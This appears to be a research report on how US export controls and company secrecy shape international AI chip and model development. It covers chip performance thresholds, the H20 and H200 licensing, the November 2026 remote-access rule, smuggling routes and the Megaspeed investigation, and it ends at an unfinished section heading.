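# How export controls and secrecy affect the international development of AI chips and models

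## What do export controls and secrecy restrict?

An export control is a rule that requires government permission, called a license, before a listed item or technology can be sent to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. Since 2022 the United States has applied such rules to the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to keep computing power from China. In 2026 the same concern extended to AI models. American developers accused Chinese companies of copying their systems, and the US government briefly controlled two models from the American company Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, reported on July 1 that both would return to their users with the Commerce Department's permission.

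AI developers also withhold a great deal voluntarily. They rarely publish how they train their best models, and most of the leading American developers do not release the models' weights either. Export controls target particular foreigners and are enforced by law, whereas a company's secrecy excludes everyone outside it, including academics in its own country, and lasts only until somebody leaks the secret, steals it or works it out.

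### From a chip design to a paid service

Training and running AI models takes computing power (compute), most of which comes from specialized chips. Governments that want to slow others' AI development tend to restrict these chips first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons. Large training runs need data centers and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Sellers can refuse to supply chips. A chip's operations per second can also be counted, which gives a rough measure of what its owner could build. Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to restrict. Ansari adds that export controls are effective only while the hardware is made in a few places.

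Nvidia, an American company, is currently the largest designer of AI chips. The American companies AMD, Google and Amazon also design them, and Huawei is the main Chinese designer. These companies design their chips with specialized software, most of it from American suppliers such as Synopsys and Cadence.

Chip factories need machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print the finest patterns, using a technique called extreme ultraviolet lithography. The Dutch government blocks exports of these machines to China. According to *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, this should in principle prevent China from making the two- and three-nanometer generations of chips. Other essential machines come from American and Japanese companies, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron.

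Chip fabrication is just as concentrated. According to Ansari, three companies dominated advanced processors as of 2023: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's leading chips, which also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean company SK hynix earned 50% of the world's revenue from this memory, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures that Jie (2026) reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*.

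According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the United States and a small number of democratic allies are the only producers of advanced chips and of many of the things needed to make them. This makes it possible to restrict China's access, but it also means that the United States depends on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, or on applying its own law abroad.

Finished chips go into data centers. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Few buyers can afford them in bulk. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 is in the United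 States and about 10% is in China.

Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 each year since 2022. At that pace, roughly 70% of the world's AI compute is less than a year old. A country that loses access to new chips therefore falls behind quickly, even if it keeps every chip it already has.

Next, in the training run, thousands of chips work for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that the model learns. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Unlike a chip, which is scarce and sits in one place, the weights are a file that can be copied easily. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the model closed and sell its outputs over a network. Their customers never receive the weights, but a rival can train its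 own model on the outputs, a practice called distillation.

| Stage | What a government can restrict | What a company can keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Sales of design software; foreign engineers' access to controlled technology | Chip blueprints |
| Chipmaking machines | Sales of machines, parts and repairs | Engineering know-how |
| Fabrication and memory | The customers a factory may supply | Production recipes, share of working chips |
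| Data center | Shipments of chips; remote access to them | Size of the installation, names of customers |
| Training run | The compute that it needs | Methods, training data |
| Weights | Transfers abroad | The weights themselves |
| Paid service | Who may use the model | Reasoning traces, unreleased models |

Governments began restricting the items in the lower rows more recently. Remote access means using chips in a data center elsewhere without possessing them. A company in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia without any chips entering China. In September 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) still listed computing through third parties among the parts of the supply chain open to China, along with older chip technology, open-source technology and, under license, some advanced chips. In November 2026, the United States restricted such rentals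 above a set amount of computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The Biden administration introduced an export control on some model weights in January 2025. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and it deleted the entry that covered the weights in November 2026. Between those two actions, the control on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 cut off users of a service that was already running.

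### How a US export control works

Most commercial goods, software and technology that leave the United States fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. *Part 732*, BIS's official guide to using the regulations, requires exporters to establish five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does, such as supporting a weapons program.

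An American company that wants to sell a server full of AI chips abroad first checks whether the server is on the Commerce Control List. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers the computers that contain them. The company classifies the server itself and is responsible for any mistake. Goods that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations but not on the list are labeled EAR99, and most of them need no license for most destinations.

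Whether the seller needs a license also depends on the destination. Each entry on the list gives a reason for control, such as national security, and a grid called the Country Chart shows which reasons apply to each country. If the grid has an X for that country and reason, the seller needs a license unless a published exception applies.

A sale may need a license because of the buyer or the intended use, even if the destination's square on the country chart is blank. The Entity List names foreign organizations to which nobody may send controlled items without a license. BIS (2020) notes that this can include goods that would otherwise not need one. A listed company in a Chinese city may therefore need a license for an ordinary American component that its neighbor can buy freely. An item's use can also trigger a license requirement. For example, the remote-access rule applies when a seller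 knows that the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The published exceptions rarely cover restricted users or uses, so the seller usually has to apply to BIS, which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

Because most AI chips are made in Taiwan, US controls on them depend largely on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. A chip that TSMC makes on American machines can fall under US law even if it never enters the United States. The rule usually applies only if the product is of a specified kind and is going to a specified country or customer. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* dates one such license requirement, tied to certain companies on the Entity List, to August 2020. That requirement was aimed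 mainly at Huawei. In December 2024 BIS added versions of the rule that cover chipmaking equipment, along with new controls on high-bandwidth memory.

Under a separate rule, foreign goods that contain American parts come under US law once their controlled American content exceeds a set share of the whole.

An export can also take place inside the United States. According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person in the country counts as a "deemed export." If a chip company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is in the country on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country. Permanent residents and naturalized citizens do not count as foreign persons under this rule. Because the field recruits from all over the world, export controls also restrict which of its workers can see controlled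 technology.

The regulations deliberately exclude most technology and software that is already publicly available, with exceptions for some encryption software and firearm designs. A published paper needs no license, and ordinarily neither does a model whose weights anyone may download. Whether export controls can apply therefore often depends on whether the developer chooses to publish.

### What companies keep to themselves

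Developers keep several things secret, and some stay secret longer than others. Training methods include how to prepare data, what order to train in, and how to keep a long run from failing. Staff take some of this knowledge with them when they change jobs, and other laboratories may discover the same methods independently. Training data is easier to keep secret, and companies have both legal and competitive reasons not to disclose its sources.

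Weights are the most valuable secret and the most fragile, because a thief who copies them once has the whole model without paying to train it. For this reason, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) includes both weight security and chip controls in its plan for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. Developers who publish their weights can still keep their data and methods secret, and many do.

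Each answer that a closed model gives customers reveals a little about the model. Reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model writes while working toward an answer, are especially useful to someone trying to copy the model because they contain the steps as well as the result. A developer can hide these traces or show only a summary. It can also keep an entire model for internal use, in which case outsiders may not know how far the technology has come.

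### Three aims behind the restrictions

Officials tend to cite several goals at once when defending AI controls. Assessing each goal separately is useful because a measure can achieve one and fail at another.

The oldest aim is to deny military capability to a rival. The Congressional Research Service describes the chip controls as partly a response to China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the armed forces draw on advances in commercial technology. If the army can use civilian laboratories' work, banning sales to the army alone achieves little, so the controls have to cover those laboratories too. Controls with a military aim therefore also have large commercial effects.

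Keeping a commercial lead is a separate goal, though leaders in Washington and Beijing treat chips and AI as vital to both prosperity and security. A competitor in Seoul or Paris threatens that lead as much as one in Shenzhen. Selling chips abroad may also protect the lead better than withholding them, since foreign customers who build on American chips are likely to keep buying them. When it announced the remote-access rule, BIS (2026) promised both to promote American technology around the world and to keep sensitive technology from those who would use it against the United States.

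The last aim is to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, such as help with making a pathogen or breaking into a power grid. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this separately from rivalry between great powers. They are concerned here with "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, and argue that every nation has an interest in stopping them. On that view, China is a possible partner, even though it is the target of the military aim. An American company could also spread dangerous capabilities everywhere by publishing the weights of a model able to design weapons, however strict the chip rules were.

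Each aim therefore needs its own evidence. If chip controls set Chinese laboratories back by a year, that is direct evidence about the commercial lead and perhaps about military strength. It is very weak evidence about whether the controls hinder terrorists, who can download freely available models.

### When is a control protectionist?

Protectionism is government policy, such as tariffs and import quotas, that shields domestic producers from foreign competition. Security controls also interfere with trade, but governments justify them by the harm someone could do with the item, and any profit to domestic companies is a side effect.

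Export controls don't fit the first description well, because they cost domestic sellers money. Nvidia, for example, loses customers when Washington forbids a sale. But American AI developers, who buy the same chips, gain when foreign competitors can't get enough of them. Whether a measure protects domestic producers therefore depends on which producers are considered, and at which stage.

A rule's design is a better guide to whether it is protectionist than officials' motives, which are hard to observe and can be mixed. A security control should treat equally risky buyers alike, whatever their nationality, and loosen when the risk falls. A rule looks protectionist when it favors domestic companies more than the risk can explain, or when the government could have achieved the same safety with less damage to foreign competitors.

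The November 2026 rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The stated reason is the risk of diversion, meaning that chips move on to buyers who are not allowed to have them. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States, provided that the seller reports the transaction. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. There is a fair security argument for this, since US authorities can more easily investigate and punish an American company. But a rule aimed only at preventing diversion could offer the exclusion to any operator that accepted equally close supervision, wherever it had its headquarters.

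## How have US controls on AI chips worked since 2022?

BIS has mostly defined the advanced chips it restricts by setting numerical limits on performance. Nvidia has twice designed chips for China that fell just below the limits. The first time, BIS changed what it measured, and the second time, the government halted sales for three months. The Trump administration has since reversed several decisions, partly during dealings with Beijing, so the rules in force in December 2026 don't follow a single plan.

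### The first limits and the chips built to fit them

In late August 2022, the US government sent Nvidia and AMD notices limiting some of their exports, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). On October 7, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a public rule on advanced chips and the computers that contain them, along with restrictions on supplies for chipmaking in China. The rule applied only to China and other highly controlled countries.

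BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers processed

Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It performs twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. When the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. TPP excludes the doubled speeds that Nvidia also advertises, which assume that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros.

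The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached two limits: a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 and a link speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's best chip at the time, the A100, had a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. The second limit made some sense, because a large training run spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But because the rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, Nvidia could avoid it by lowering the link speed alone. It cut the speed to 400 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and, later, the H800. The H800 kept the H100's TPP, which was more than three times the limit.

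BIS closed this gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023. It dropped the link-speed test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own to bring a chip under the controls. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, to prevent buyers from assembling a powerful system from many small chips, each below the TPP limit. A lower tier began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

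Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Dividing TPP by the chip's area of about 814 square millimeters gives a performance density of about 2.9, also just under the limit for density.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Treatment for sales to China |
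|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Allowed until the 2023 revision |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | Allowed until the 2023 revision |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Halted in April 2025, allowed back in July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licenses since January 2026 |

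### Why the H20 was better than its TPP suggests

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP but faster memory, and memory speed often matters more than TPP for running a finished model. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip reads the model's weights from memory but does comparatively little arithmetic with them.

For a single user, the H20 can generate text about 20% faster than the H100, the chip that the rules were meant to keep out of China. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes in total. The chip must read all the weights from memory to write each token. The H20's memory can supply 4,000 gigabytes per second, so each pass takes 17.5 milliseconds and the chip can write at most 57 tokens per second. The H100's memory supplies 3,350 gigabytes per second, which allows about 48. The arithmetic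 for each token, roughly 140 billion operations, takes less than half a millisecond even on the H20, so memory speed sets the limit.

That advantage shrinks when many people use the model at once, because a data center can read the weights once and use them to write a token for each user in a batch. In this simplified example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 users on the H20 and almost 300 on the H100. Training also processes many tokens in parallel, so it depends heavily on arithmetic, and the H20 is a poor choice for it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed, is an exception. Fast memory helps there because much of the work is writing.

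TPP has also become a less complete measure. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory doubled only about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. As arithmetic gets further ahead of memory, more tasks are limited by how fast a chip can fetch data.

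BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, mainly to stop China from making its own AI chips. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and added 140 organizations to the Entity List, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The memory control covered stacks sold separately but not memory already attached to a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 with 96 gigabytes of it.

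In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20, or any chip that matched its memory speed or link speed, to China. TPP does not measure either speed. Three months later, with the chip unchanged, officials assured Nvidia that sales could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Wccftech's *House CCP Committee's Chair* reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that the H20 had contributed significantly to the rise of DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies. In August, the administration said that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

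### The rule that never took effect

While Nvidia was selling the H20, the Biden administration tried to control where advanced chips went in the rest of the world. BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule would have required a license to send the most advanced chips to any country, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). It also covered the weights of some closed models.

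Exceptions would have removed much of the burden for 18 close allies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes another exception for small amounts of compute, open to every country not under a US arms embargo. American companies and some from allied countries could apply for a single authorization to build data centers around the world. For most other countries, the rule set a national cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

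The case for a worldwide rule was that a chip sold to a third country can be resold or rented to a Chinese company, but American companies and several friendly governments protested. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

Lawyers and officials disagree about what the law required in the meantime. The Washington think tank FDD (2026), which favors stricter controls, says that suspending the rule let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a license for over a year, and that the Commerce Department belatedly acknowledged this in May 2026. BIS's guidance supports a different reading. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that companies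 headquartered in China needed a license wherever they received the chips, under a requirement that predates the Diffusion Rule. The suspension affected only sales that did not involve such companies.

If BIS is right, there was never a legal gap for Chinese buyers. But an exporter could easily have thought there was, because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten the same parts of the regulations and BIS published its clarification about a year after the suspension. Morrison Foerster also says it was unclear during this period which parts of the rule remained valid. Even if the requirement was legally sound, it would not have stopped many sales by exporters who didn't know about it.

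### Licensed H200 sales

After a summit with President Xi in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the H100's processor and much better memory, so this was a far larger concession than allowing sales of the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* put the decision into effect in January 2026. Until then, BIS presumed it would refuse any license application for these sales, but it now reviews each one on its merits if the chip meets certain conditions.

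A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The firm gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limit just above an existing product. In 2022, by contrast, Nvidia designed chips to fit the limit then in force. The 2026 rule also requires the chip to have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip to fit.

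The seller must certify that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reported. The number of chips sold to China may not exceed 50% of the number sold in the United States, according to Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

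The US government also charges a 25% tariff on H200 chips bound for China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they enter the United States before going on to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government taxes the chips as imports. The tariff has no obvious security function, because it doesn't make the chips less useful to Chinese laboratories, but it gives the government a financial reason to approve sales.

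The government has issued far more licenses than Chinese buyers have used. BIS approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that sellers had asked to send to Chinese companies, according to congressional records described in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent received approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. Both are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the department added some approved buyers only after BIS had approved their licenses.

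Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on July 14 that H200 exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the Chinese government had become the main obstacle. It wants Chinese companies to depend less on American chips, and in August it was approving imports case by case. Each company's US license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

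In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter ending October 25. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

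These figures are hard to reconcile. At an illustrative price of $25,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, so most of the stock in Hong Kong must have been counted in another period's sales or not yet counted as sold. Still, the number of licenses is clearly a poor measure of how much compute reached Chinese data centers.

As of early December 2026, H200 sales to China remain legal with a license. BIS has approved hundreds of thousands of chips, and Nvidia has no current plans to ship more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Nvidia's older chips need no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

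Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the performance of the best chips under export controls with that of the best chips buyers in restricted countries can get. They estimate that the H200 decision would cut this gap from a factor of 23.6 to a factor of 3.54. This reduction of about 6.7 times matches the ratio of the H200's TPP to the H20's.

A gap of 3.54 means a Chinese laboratory would need three or four H200s to match the peak arithmetic speed of one top American chip. It would also need more electricity and more equipment to connect them, so the real disadvantage is somewhat larger. The estimate compares individual chips and does not account for how many each side has. If the fastest chips keep doubling in speed every 1.43 years and the H200 remains the best chip China can buy, the gap will return to 23.6 in about four years.

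### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent the Nvidia H100 chips that US controls stopped them from buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

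BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50) took effect on November 19. The rule restricts the supply of chips to data centers rather than simply declaring that renting is an export. A seller needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China and Hong Kong. The requirement also covers later transfers, such as when an operator acquires chips for one purpose and then starts renting them to Chinese customers.

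Compute is significant if its total TPP exceeds 12,000,000. Each H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them. About 2,400 of the older A100s would reach it, but so would only about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, so the limit will allow fewer chips as they become more powerful.

This threshold is small compared with the data centers that train frontier models, but a customer can still do useful work below it. Running 760 H100s for 90 days gives about 1.6 million chip-hours, more than half of the roughly 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported using on the similar H800 to train its V3 model in 2024.

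To stop operators from staying below the limit by spreading Chinese customers over several sites, the rule adds up the compute in "linked data centers", meaning networked sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Four sites that each rent 200 H100s to Chinese companies would together exceed the limit if they are linked, but apparently not if they are unconnected. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether to separate their Chinese customers' compute from everyone else's.

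Splitting the work across sites this way seriously hampers training, because the chips must exchange data constantly. It matters much less for running a finished model, because each site can run its own copy. The rule therefore probably restricts training more than use, which fits BIS's stated purpose of preventing companies in countries of concern from training advanced models.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it considers them less of a threat. The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it may be hard to enforce. The same chips can switch from recommending videos to training a language model within a day, and the operator would have to know which its customer was doing.

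Data centers that already provided significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". BIS can't reach the chips operators already have, but the threat is real because they depend on a steady supply of new ones. BIS also made statements about whether some earlier rental arrangements were lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls those statements contestable. The public can comment until January 19, but the rule is already in force.

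The new license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies to advanced chips even if no Chinese customer is involved. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting other senior officials, so BIS can extend the rule quickly if chips start moving through, say, the Philippines instead. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status under the export control system.

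The other provision applies to chip factories, which can't always tell what a customer's design is for. A Chinese company could describe a data center processor as a chip for something else and have TSMC make it. Since early 2025, factories have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data center chip unless they can show otherwise, for instance by showing that it has too few transistors. The November rule gives factories fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer comes from a country that needs a license for AI chips. This now seems to include designers in Singapore and Malaysia as well as Chinese ones.

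### Who decides, and for how long

BIS normally writes these rules, but according to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed the bureau to issue it. That lends some support to Caputo and Curi (2026), whose sources in *Scoop* said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick repeatedly delayed limits on Nvidia's chip sales to China after President Trump had approved action three times. Suspicions that the Singapore company Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China added to the pressure for a rule.

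The dispute extends to individual licenses. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. He sometimes did so over other agencies' objections, according to Stanciuc's account of that reporting in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026). These accounts rest on anonymous sources. Congress may learn more on December 17, when Lutnick is due to testify publicly before the Senate Banking Committee (Semblen, *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports*).

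Case-by-case review gives officials a lot of room for disagreements like these. They can refuse a buyer with military ties while approving an online shop, which a fixed limit doesn't allow. But they can also trade approvals for concessions or revenue, and outsiders have trouble checking their reasons. The public learned the scale of the H200 approvals only when a congressional committee released the records.

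Frequent changes also weaken the controls. The 2022 limits lasted 13 months and the halt on H20 sales lasted three months, but companies plan data centers several years ahead. Chinese buyers have good reason to stockpile chips when they expect a rule to tighten, and they can wait when they expect it to loosen. They cannot count on American supply even when sales are legal.

If a government set similar limits on AI models, developers could redesign their products to avoid them even more easily than chipmakers can. Nvidia announced the A800 only about a month after the October 2022 rule, because it could slow down the links on a chip it already made. A developer can change a model's size, or restrict what it will do for a customer, without manufacturing anything. In January 2026, BIS limited eligibility to products already on sale, a condition that would also be awkward for models because developers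 replace them every few months.

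## How do restricted chips still reach Chinese developers?

Chinese developers get foreign computing power by buying chips under US licenses, using chips they bought before the rules tightened, buying smuggled chips, and renting chips in other countries. Of these, only smuggling was clearly illegal before November 2026. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The estimate doesn't separate the two, so it doesn't show how much of that supply was illegal.

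### Legal and illegal routes

Licensed purchases have supplied relatively few chips so far. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China between December 2025, when the US government allowed the sales, and early November 2026. That is less than 5% of the number for which BIS had approved licenses.

Stockpiled chips are also legal, though they soon fall behind newer ones. A Chinese company that bought A800s in early 2023 or H20s in 2024 can keep using them, because the later rules restricted new sales.

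Renting chips abroad was generally legal, according to Grunewald, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China. Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies were renting them as late as August 2026. In November, Reuters cited three unnamed people who said Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad before Washington tightened its rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). The remote-access rule took effect a week later.

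Some analysts think the United States was better off when Chinese laboratories could legally rent restricted chips. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) points out that American companies earned the profits, and that the US government could monitor the laboratories and cut off their access almost instantly. Monitoring them and cutting off their access both depend on knowing where the chips are and who is using them, which has proved difficult.

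Smugglers often move restricted chips to China through a company in a third country. Kondi (2026) wrote *Covert Compute* for C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that studies illicit networks. She searched public records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. She also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. Most of these institutions had ties to the government and the defense industry.

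Prosecutors have alleged much larger schemes. In March 2026, they charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok company in that case reportedly received servers worth at least $2.5 billion. Grunewald notes that these would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, an early Nvidia partner in the region, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation.

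A developer can also rent smuggled chips. Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. The distributor bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

Evidence that a Chinese company used a banned chip doesn't prove smuggling. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips in Chinese models. The developers could have used smuggled Blackwells in China or legally rented ones in Malaysia, and the traces would probably look the same in either case.

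### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. That is more than three times the number of H200s that Grunewald estimates have entered mainland China.

The Department of Justice (2026) described the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. No charges were public as of December 1, 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce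 Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*.

US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China, which the company denies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips and couldn't find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data center operators Nvidia had visited said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it didn't say how many it found there. If tens of thousands of chips really were in storage, Megaspeed was not smuggling them, but it would be unusual for a rental business to keep so many chips in storage.

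Megaspeed may also have broken the law without smuggling anything, if a Chinese company effectively owned it. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and Kondi found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. But lending money to Megaspeed would not make Alibaba its parent company, so the loan alone would not have made the rentals illegal.

#### The reported delay

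Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025, according to a New York Times report that Public Trust Tracker summarizes. The lawyer reportedly said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission. According to other reports, Commerce paused its investigation after the contact and delayed an Entity List decision for months. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) describes an inquiry by congressional Democrats into whether Nvidia influenced the case.

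Most of this comes from unnamed officials, but President Trump has partly confirmed the delay. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), an agency report based on CNN's coverage, says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over Megaspeed at a White House meeting in early November. Trump later said that Lutnick "might have delayed it" to avoid a "blow-up with China". If he did, diplomacy was at least part of the reason for the delay, whatever effect Nvidia's lawyer had.

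#### The resignation and the listing

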